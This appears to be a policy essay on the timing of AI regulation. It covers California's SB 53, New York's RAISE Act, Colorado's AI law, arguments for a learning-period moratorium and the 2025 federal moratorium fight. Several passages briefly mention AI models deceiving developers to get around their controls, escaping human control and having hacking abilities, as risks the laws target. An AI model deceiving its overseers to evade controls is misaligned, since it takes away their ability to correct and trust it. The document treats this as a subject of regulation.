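| Principle in the working group's report | Counterpart in SB 53's findings |
|---|---|
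| 1. Balance AI's benefits and material risks | Finding (d), almost word for word |
| 2. Use a broad range of evidence, including forecasts | None |
| 3. Take care over early design choices, which shape later technology and policy | None |
| 4. Build a transparent evidence environment | Finding (e), almost word for word |
| 5. Use transparency to advance accountability, competition and trust | Finding (g) |
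| 6. Protect whistleblowers, use third-party evaluations and share information publicly | Finding (h), without third-party evaluations |
| 7. Monitor harm after release through incident reports | Finding (i) |
| 8. Fit thresholds to policy goals and keep them adaptable | None |

The findings leave out the principles on evidence and early choices, which had done most to justify acting before harm.

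Legislators may have left path dependence out of SB 53's findings without rejecting the argument. Legislators often write findings to support particular provisions, and the five principles they kept match things the act does. They also left out the principle on thresholds, although the act requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, so a principle could shape the law without appearing in the findings. The omission is weak evidence that they rejected the argument from path dependence, but they evidently could justify the act without it.

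The California and New York legislatures gave reasons that were mostly about the present. They were concerned that advanced AI could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control, and they cited recent advances in model capabilities. They also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

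Two findings deal more directly with time. Finding (k) states a need for legislation to "track the frontier" of AI research and alert people to serious risks, without burdening smaller companies. According to finding (n), smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators who expected their policy window to close would have had reason to cover those models at once, or at least to authorize an agency to do so. These findings fit the working group's other main idea, that an early law should gather evidence for later ones.

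A law with that purpose depends on the quality of the evidence it collects, which late amendments reduced. The July text would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The final law, SB 53, requires a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result.

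Legislators kept one category of incident that requires no injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this requirement a world first.

### The argument in committee

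The case for acting on incomplete evidence reached legislators through their briefing papers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, acknowledges critics who thought the evidence was too thin to justify regulation and feared that premature safeguards would stifle innovation. The committee responded by citing the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*. It also interpreted Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as a call to address that dilemma, although he had not used the term.

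Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave a more specific reason to hurry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter from the company in its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September. In the letter, Anthropic predicted that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. It described the choice as governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". In this early-window argument, delay matters because competition would make voluntary disclosure less likely each year. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It already published most of what the bill required, so the law would require little change from it and would hold its rivals to the same standard.

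Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". It also thought that a model's evasion of human control was too abstract a danger to regulate without clear technical criteria. In part of its letter, the group objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the July text did not contain.

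The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but they objected more to its design than to its timing. They too cited the working group's report, pointing to its warning that small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done, and they complained that the bill would exempt such companies. In July they predicted that a compute threshold would soon become obsolete. They also compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera locations online. By September they were asking for a 60-day period to correct violations and for protection from million-dollar fines over paperwork.

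The coalition wanted a law that could adapt quickly, but it objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, because that would give away the legislature's authority. It acknowledged the tension between these positions, which legislators resolved by removing the attorney general's power to redefine coverage and keeping that decision for themselves.

They made other concessions between the two hearings. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. But they also broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

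### What Wiener and Newsom said

Wiener drew the lesson from social media most directly in the Lawfare interview in October, after the bill had become law. When one of the hosts suggested that political momentum had shifted from people worried about AI safety to those who wanted faster development, Wiener replied that most people were somewhere in between. He said they valued the internet but also knew that "maybe we should have done something about data privacy a long time ago", and felt much the same about social media.

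He was describing public opinion, not giving his reason for writing SB 53. He then said that legislators should choose good policy whichever way the pendulum has swung, which suggests that he did not believe strongly in policy windows.

In a keynote speech on 8 July, Wiener had used the same examples for a different purpose, as evidence of inaction by Congress. Capitol Weekly (2025), which covers California politics, reports him saying that Congress had passed no law on data privacy, social media or net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He was therefore not surprised that Congress had done nothing of substance to "get ahead of the risks" of AI. This argument would justify state action for as long as Congress remained inactive.

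He traced the bill to a series of dinners and salons where people from AI companies and startups told him they were worried about relying on non-binding pledges. His office gave a similar reason after the legislature passed SB 53, saying SB 53 would write voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. The office also quoted the working group's finding that evidence of risk had grown since March. It did not mention social media or a closing window in its release.

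Wiener saw an advantage in creating CalCompute before the state had found the money for it, because doing so would get a "foot in the door". This is an argument from path dependence, since an existing institution is easier to fund than a proposed one.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the experts had given California a roadmap to regulate frontier AI "prudently and proactively". He wanted to balance innovation with safety and increase public confidence in AI. He also hoped to offer a "blueprint" to other governments while the United States had no national standards, and to press the federal government to adopt some. If it did, he wanted California's law to align with them without weakening the state's protections. He did not say that a later law would be harder to pass or less effective.

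In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), the working group's three leaders welcomed the act as a move towards "trust but verify". They expected further breakthroughs as AI continued its "long journey of development", and asked policymakers to keep emphasising scientific review. Their report had warned three months earlier that policy windows do not stay open.

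### New York's narrow window

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. They introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, describes duties very similar to California's. Large developers must publish detailed safety plans, follow them, review them every year and justify any change within 30 days. But they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and must do so whenever they reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law, write rules and publish an annual report.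 Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The bill that the legislature passed in June had allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

Hochul secured the changes through a chapter amendment, New York's term for a follow-up law revising a bill the governor has agreed to sign. When she announced her signature, she said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This explains why the final version moved so close to SB 53. Her argument is for consistency between states, so the first state to legislate could not have made it.

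The RAISE Act's sponsors talked about timing far more than Wiener or Newsom did. Gounardes's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (August 2025) refers to a "growing consensus among experts" that the time left for dealing with the gravest dangers through policy "may close soon". The sponsors repeated the claim when Hochul signed the bill, and Bores said that New York was "seizing this narrow window".

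The sponsors' evidence for this claim was thin. Both announcements quote a single report's statement that the opportunity for effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". The August release links to the California report. "Not indefinitely" is much weaker than "soon", and one report does not establish a consensus. The sponsors also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, but as evidence of AI's dangers, not of a deadline for legislation. They did not say whether the opportunity would close because models would become harder to control or because politicians would lose interest. A developer's rapid progress might support the first explanation, and the lobbying against the bill might support the second.

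Their other reasons were more concrete. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. It also cited existing misuse of American models in Chinese surveillance and Cambodian scams. In November, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025) appealed to the government's basic duty to protect the public. Wayne Spence led a public employees' union.

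The sponsors also argued that other governments had shown such rules to be workable. In August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Gounardes said that companies could no longer claim that safeguards like RAISE were impossible. After Newsom signed SB 53, the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* drew the same conclusion from California's law. If New York had legislated first, the sponsors would have had to predict that companies could comply instead of pointing to companies that had already agreed to similar rules.

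Opponents in New York warned of economic damage. On 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025) told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine the state's position as a major centre for AI. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body with more than 1,200 member companies, had opposed the bill the day before in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025). According to the sponsors, technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

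### Other frontier bills

Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that an Illinois bill shared New York's aim of making frontier companies more open about how they manage the most severe risks. The bill would have required companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. California dropped its audit requirement from SB 53 three months later.

California returned to outside scrutiny in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI safety risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's Democratic author, justified it by recent news in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He said people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful systems, working with AI agents, posed real threats to humanity, and that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to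 assess such risks itself. The legislature passed the bill before that news arrived, so the news cannot explain the vote. But the bill's passage shows that California's policy window had not closed with SB 53.

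## The case for waiting before regulating

Unlike the RAISE Act's sponsors, who thought the window for legislation was about to close, Adam Thierer thought legislators were moving far too fast. Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In May 2024 he proposed that Congress adopt a "learning period" moratorium, which would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms, and overridden many state and local AI laws.

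He expected waiting to give new kinds of AI "breathing space" to grow, which mattered most to small firms and open-source developers. It would also give policymakers time to find out which problems needed rules and to test their predictions before acting on them. Meanwhile, civil rights, consumer protection and other existing laws would still apply to AI, and federal agencies would review how far those laws covered it.

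Thierer repeated the proposal in April 2025, in comments to a House working group. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he explains that he would have preferred Congress to preempt state AI laws outright, but doubted that it could agree on what should replace them. A moratorium would avoid that disagreement. At a minimum, he wanted it to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, as SB 1047 would have done. He didn't say how long it should last.

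He also made an early-window argument for a federal law to preempt state ones. In 2024 he urged Congress to act "before it is too late", and by September 2025 he was calling this a "once-in-a-generation moment". The number of state laws was growing, and he thought they could do lasting damage to a national market.

### Two earlier pauses

Thierer's main precedents are a tax law and a spaceflight law. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from introducing taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. It was originally a three-year measure, but Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

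The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred federal regulators from setting most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft unless a flight had killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to it. Regulators could still protect people on the ground. Congress first set the restriction to expire in 2012 but has repeatedly extended it, and it now expires in 2028.

Thierer describes both laws as ways to help a market grow while officials studied what policy would be best, but he names no better rule that came out of either pause. Congress may have learned from the tax ban that it was worth keeping. Even so, in neither case has the government yet waited, studied and then regulated, as the term "learning period" suggests. Both pauses outlasted their original deadlines, and a moratorium on AI laws could easily do the same.

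The stakes were also different. A state that waits to tax internet access loses some revenue but can start collecting whenever the law allows. Spaceflight risked the lives of only a few passengers, who had chosen to go. The 2004 law also let regulators respond to an accident or a near miss, a safeguard that Thierer's outline for AI lacks.

In his 2024 proposal, he admitted that such laws had worked "to varying effect". He complained that the Federal Communications Commission had mostly ignored a requirement in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to refrain from regulating in certain cases.

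### The internet as a success

Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, given to a House subcommittee in May 2025, calls the early internet years "one of the greatest public policy success stories of our lifetimes", though many senators remember them as the start of a mistake. Congress and the Clinton administration let digital technology be "born free". They created no federal internet bureau or state computer commissions, so entrepreneurs could launch products without asking permission. By 2022 the digital economy accounted for about 10 per cent of American GDP and 8.9 million jobs. According to Thierer, Europe regulated first and ruined its own industry.

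These figures show that the American industry became enormous, but they can't show how much of its growth came from lawmakers' restraint. The United States also had more venture capital than Europe and a huge market with one main language. And output figures leave out the harms the senators complained about, some of which they blamed on Section 230, a law from the same period.

Other advocates of waiting directly addressed the lesson from social media. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from a conservative think tank, reads the phrase "we need to get ahead of this thing" as a tacit admission that legislators were too slow with social media. It doesn't dispute that, but argues that haste was producing bad bills, with more than 1,000 proposed in the states that year alone. It cites data privacy, where 19 states had passed separate laws since 2018. A senior executive at a large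 technology company had told the article's author that the company could defend itself legally but might never be "technically compliant".

The privacy example also counts against waiting. States wrote their own laws while Congress failed to pass one, as AEI laments. AEI argues that a moratorium would put pressure on Congress, because federal lawmakers could no longer point to the states as proof that someone was dealing with the problem. The history of the tax ban gives some reason to doubt this, since Congress found it easier to keep renewing the ban than to decide what should follow it.

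### Collingridge's dilemma, turned on the law

Advocates of waiting rely on the control dilemma as much as their opponents do. They agree that people know little about a technology at the start and that early choices are hard to undo, but they apply this concern to legislation itself. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (The National Law Review, 2025) predicts that an AI law will become "very hard to amend or remove", because special interests will defend it and legislators will not want to admit a mistake. It also warns that rules written for today's models could discourage safer or more efficient designs.

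Some of the harm from regulating early would be hard to see. The same article cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers sharply reduced innovation in medical implants made from those polymers. A legislature may never hear about this kind of harm, because patients cannot complain about an implant that nobody invented. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that AI is a collection of very different methods, so any legal definition is likely to cover too much or too little.

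Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that "time is not of the essence," because good policy comes from experience, and rules on new products such as AI companions cut that experience short.

### Colorado's law

These critics' best evidence comes from Colorado. On 17 May 2024, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped decide matters such as loans, jobs and medical care. Developers would have had to assess the risk of discrimination and report significant problems to the attorney general. Companies using the systems would have had to manage that risk, review the systems every year, tell people when AI was making important decisions about them, and let them appeal.

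Polis signed the AI regulation bill "with reservations", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked Congress to replace state laws with a national approach. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a statute. Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, had planned to pair it with a Connecticut bill, but went ahead alone after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto. The attorney general's office, unlike Polis, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards.

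The governor signed anyway because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which he told reporters would leave "ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Within a month, he and other state leaders had promised to revise the law.

The time was too short. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their 2025 session, Polis endorsed a federal moratorium on laws like Colorado's, and the legislature then postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional discrimination violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. In late April 2026 a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's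 *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

The legislature then moved quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that senators introduced a replacement on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Constangy, describes a much narrower regime of transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. If an automated system helps to turn someone down for a job or a loan, that person must get a plain explanation within 30 days, and can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

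Thierer and his allies were right about much of what happened in Colorado. The drafters had not worked out whom the law should cover or what companies would have to do, and businesses spent two years preparing for requirements that kept changing. The prediction that an early law would be nearly impossible to remove was less accurate, since Colorado replaced its law almost unanimously before the revised start date. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, counts two years and three legislative sessions of attempts to change the law. That is slow compared with the pace of AI, but fast compared with changes to the EU's biofuel targets.

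The law was also easy to change because it had not yet taken effect, which won't always be the case. No company had already paid for a full compliance system and wanted rivals to bear the same cost. The change mainly lightened duties, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to tighten a law. Legislators were responding to objections, a lawsuit and their own second thoughts rather than to experience, since they never saw whether the original rules reduced discrimination.

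The replacement law is easier to correct in some ways. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets the attorney general make rules clarifying when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines much of the law's reach. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking them to court. That grace period then expires, so the law will become stricter without another vote. The attorney general must also report on enforcement each year from January 2028, but that duty is in the same subsection as the grace period, so it too expires, after two reports. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

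Businesses still want more time. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised version in October, keeping the January start date and promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

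### What waiting is worth

Economists have a general argument for delay. If a choice is hard to reverse and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a benefit they call option value. A small example with invented numbers shows when that value exists.

Suppose a new technology has a one in four chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will do 100 units of harm unless someone restricts it. A rule would prevent the harm but also eliminate 20 units of benefits, 2 of them in the first year. After a year everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous, and by then a dangerous one will have done 10 units of harm.

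| What the legislature does | Average cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Never regulates | 25 | ¼ × 100 |
| Passes a permanent rule now | 20 | 20 in every case |
| Waits a year, then regulates only if there is danger | 7 | ¼ × (10 + 18) |
| Waits a year, but the harm is irreversible | 25 | ¼ × 100 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then regulates | 20.5 | ¼ × 10 + 18 |
| Passes a rule now and repeals it after a year if there is no danger | 6.5 | ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 2 |

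A legislature that had to decide once and for all would regulate, because the expected loss is 20 with regulation and 25 without it. The argument for a learning period is that a legislature that can wait does far better, since three times out of four it avoids an unnecessary rule.

The advantage of waiting disappears if a dangerous technology does all its damage in the first year, or makes later damage unstoppable by then. A rule is useless by the time legislators know about the danger, and waiting results in a loss of 25 units. With these numbers, waiting stops being better than a permanent rule once the first year's harm exceeds 62 units. Waiting also loses its value if nobody learns anything during the year.

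The economist Gans (2024) applied similar reasoning to the pace of AI adoption. Economic Policy's summary of the work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, explains that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess until people use the technology in real markets. Slowing adoption would therefore also slow learning. But Gans's case for learning by use depends on being able to withdraw the technology or fix it later. That condition is plausible for a hiring tool but fails for a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

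The option in the last row of the table is close to what Collingridge recommended, and it does slightly better than waiting. That result depends on the assumption that legislators can learn as much with the rule in place as without it, which Dickinson and Frazier would dispute. Officials would indeed learn little about how people use AI companions if they banned them, but they would learn more with a duty to report accidents than without one.

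A moratorium is also different from waiting. A legislature that waits can act as soon as the evidence arrives, whereas a state under a moratorium depends on Congress to act or let the ban lapse. AEI concedes that the best objection it has heard is that a moratorium removes options. It replies that a legislature's freedom to regulate at any moment is a cost to investors, and that a fixed pause would give companies certainty. That trade is reasonable if the main danger is lost investment, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes waiting valuable. The House of Representatives had approved a ten-year moratorium, which AEI thought was too long. It preferred five years.

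### Rules as experiments

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich reject the choice between a bad early law and no law. In their February 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, they call it a fallacy to think that governments have "one shot" at regulating AI, because people make the rules and can change them as they learn more. They argue that waiting is also a decision with consequences, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They want regulators to gather evidence continuously and adjust the rules as they go, and they would see amendments as a sign that the system was working.

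On this view Colorado's reversal is less embarrassing than Thierer makes it sound. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede much of his point about entrenchment. Rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. Their remedy requires agencies that can learn, and a government cannot create those quickly. *Radical Optionality* argues that officials should build the capacity to govern advanced AI now, while they are still unsure which rules it needs, because hiring and training people takes so long that a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare.

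Thierer himself moved some way towards this position. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, he still asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models in his testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). But he also wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of those models, with more money and authority if necessary, and said Congress could consider new transparency requirements. By then his disagreement with the supporters of SB 53 was largely about which government should act.

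## The 2025 fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures. The ban was in a section about modernising federal computer systems, according to Sullivan (2025) in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. It attracted little debate. The bill would have failed if one supporter had voted against it, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she would have done so had she known about the ban, according to RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*.

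### What the House passed

Sullivan quotes wording under which no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The version the House passed referred to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such systems once they had entered interstate commerce, according to the law firm Proskauer. Because the clause barred enforcement, it covered existing laws as well as future ones.

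The moratorium was also broad. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supported it and published a guide, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). According to the guide, an "automated decision system" included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. A formula for ranking loan applicants could qualify.

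During the ten years, states could still enforce general laws that treated AI like any other system doing the same job, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. They could also enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. They could enforce few laws that singled out AI for restrictions.

### The Senate version

Supporters put the ban in a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the 60 that most contested bills need. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from such a bill if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their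 AI laws for ten years.

A state could now formally keep its AI laws by refusing the money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought states had less choice than that because the language held the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme hostage, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

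Most Democrats opposed the ban, so Cruz could lose only a few Republican votes. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee all had objections. Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, and on 29 June the two announced a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemption for voices mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to clone musicians' voices.

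But the exemption covered these laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A coalition of more than 130 organisations objected that states had passed many of these laws precisely to deal with algorithms, so the laws "burden AI systems by design". Their letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. For example, a law requiring a video app to stop recommending self-harm clips to children protects children but also burdens the recommendation system. Courts would have had to decide case by case whether the burden was undue, and companies would have had a strong incentive to bring those cases.

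Cantwell made the same point and some weaker ones. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids" and warned that social media companies would use it against families suing them. She also said it would override state laws on robocalls, including an Arkansas law from 1981. That reading is a stretch, at least under the House's definition, because a machine can dial a list of numbers without machine learning or data analysis. But her example shows how much the drafters had left for the courts to decide.

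### The vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. the next day. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. That vote may have been a mistake, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025).

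The margin is a poor measure of how senators felt about the moratorium, because once Cruz lacked the votes to win, his allies had nothing to gain by supporting it in the dawn vote. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes his claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. It also quotes Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group opposed the ban, as saying that only hours earlier the ban had looked like it might survive.

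### The case for a pause

Supporters of the moratorium pointed to the large number of state AI bills and thought legislators were moving too fast. Frazier and Thierer argued that even modest laws would together become a burden, and gave the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as examples. Each would have required its own reports and outside audits, and they thought the costs would fall hardest on small laboratories and startups. The RAISE Act is an odd example of this, since its duties fell on large developers.

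The most common argument for the moratorium was that AI companies should not face different rules in every state. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025), adding that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency two years earlier, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it very hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. These are reasons to have one national law, but they would apply equally in 2035, so they support acting quickly only if state laws become harder to displace over time.

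There is some evidence that they do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes how California's 2018 privacy law changed business practices across the country. Companies that have rebuilt their systems around one state's rules may not want to do it again, and state officials rarely want to give up their powers. But Frazier and Thierer's own precedents suggest that Congress can still unify a market after years of costly fragmentation. It stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978 and ended their economic regulation of trucking in 1994, when both industries were decades old.

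The other precedents on Frazier and Thierer's list offer less support for a moratorium. For medicines, medical devices and many aspects of national banking, Congress replaced state rules with its own. The ban on internet taxes is a closer match because Congress left the field mostly open and relied on existing law. Frazier and Thierer counted this as a success and wanted to repeat it.

The pause was also supposed to give Congress time to write a national framework, but the proposal did not require Congress to use it that way. A ban that satisfied the industry for ten years would have removed one of the main pressures on Congress to act.

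### The case against ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known objection based on timing in the New York Times on 5 June. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz, and said that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, while "in 10 years, all bets are off". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he found the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws understandable. He proposed a federal transparency standard for AI developers instead. He thought that a moratorium without a federal plan would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

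Anthropic had the same commercial interest in such a standard as in SB 53. Amodei's argument against the moratorium requires only that nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead, not that his two-year forecast is right. Most of his opponents would accept that claim, since they used the same uncertainty to argue against early rules. That uncertainty gives a legislature a reason to avoid detailed rules, but also an equally good reason not to rule them out for ten years.

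The obvious reply is that the moratorium would have bound only the states, so Congress could have legislated the day after it passed. Events in 2026 give this reply some support. In April, nine months after the vote, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about the national security risks of AI. After the announcement, the White House ordered a voluntary programme to evaluate frontier models before release, and in June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a related model from public use. So the federal government could respond quickly to a surprise, and no state had comparable powers. But it responded by executive action, using laws written for other purposes, while Congress passed nothing.

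Much of the opposition to the moratorium therefore rested on a prediction that Congress would not act. Cantwell supported that prediction with the history of social media. "We cannot make the same mistake now that AI is becoming more pervasive," she said at a later hearing on children's screen time, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. She concluded that Congress could not "tell states to stand down".

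Cantwell's comparison to social media was more modest than the one senators made in 2023. Blumenthal had used it to argue that Congress should legislate before it was too late, which raises the question of whether an earlier law would have worked. Cantwell needed only to show that Congress had failed to act on one technology and might well fail again on the next. Her evidence was good but not perfect, because Congress could pass a narrow law on AI when the harm was obvious and almost nobody would defend it. In May 2025 it had just sent Trump a bipartisan bill with stricter penalties for distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

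The states, by contrast, were passing laws. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," Blackburn said on the Senate floor about protection for children and performers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that local officials are often the first to hear complaints about new technology, because people encounter it in a particular school, workplace or housing office. It cites a 2008 Illinois law that required companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Years later, that law led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook over its automatic tagging of faces in photographs. Illinois legislators almost certainly did not have that product in mind, and a ten-year freeze on such laws in 2008 would have lasted until 2018.

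Conservatives and libertarians made versions of this argument too. Jason Pye, a libertarian policy analyst, wrote in RealClearMarkets that state laws can show Congress what works. He said preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were on its way to writing its own framework. He also recalled that Cruz had once accused the Obama administration of using federal education money to "blackmail" the states.

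### Which choice was harder to undo?

Supporters of the moratorium feared that early state laws would become permanent, while opponents feared ten years in which nobody could respond to new harms. The five questions about a law's flexibility that follow from Collingridge's work apply to both concerns.

| Question | House moratorium | A state AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | One state's legislature and governor |
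| How fast? | After ten years, unless Congress agrees sooner | Often at the next yearly session |
| In which direction? | States may ease rules for AI but not tighten them | Either |
| Can it reach unforeseen risks? | Only through general laws or a new federal one | Yes, if legislators amend it |
| Does it produce information? | About AI without special state rules | About how particular rules work |

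The moratorium does worse on most of these. It could have passed the Senate with 51 votes because it was part of a budget bill, but a separate bill to repeal it would usually have needed 60. Its expiry date was a real safeguard, but a weaker one than it looks, because Congress repeatedly renewed the earlier pauses that Thierer admired. Even if the ban had ended on time, the industry would have spent ten years building products and lobbying operations without AI-specific state rules, and companies would have had the same reasons to resist change as they have under any settled arrangement.

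Most state laws have no expiry date, but Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law within two years, before it had taken effect. If a state keeps a bad law, the other 49 are still free to learn from the mistake and avoid it.

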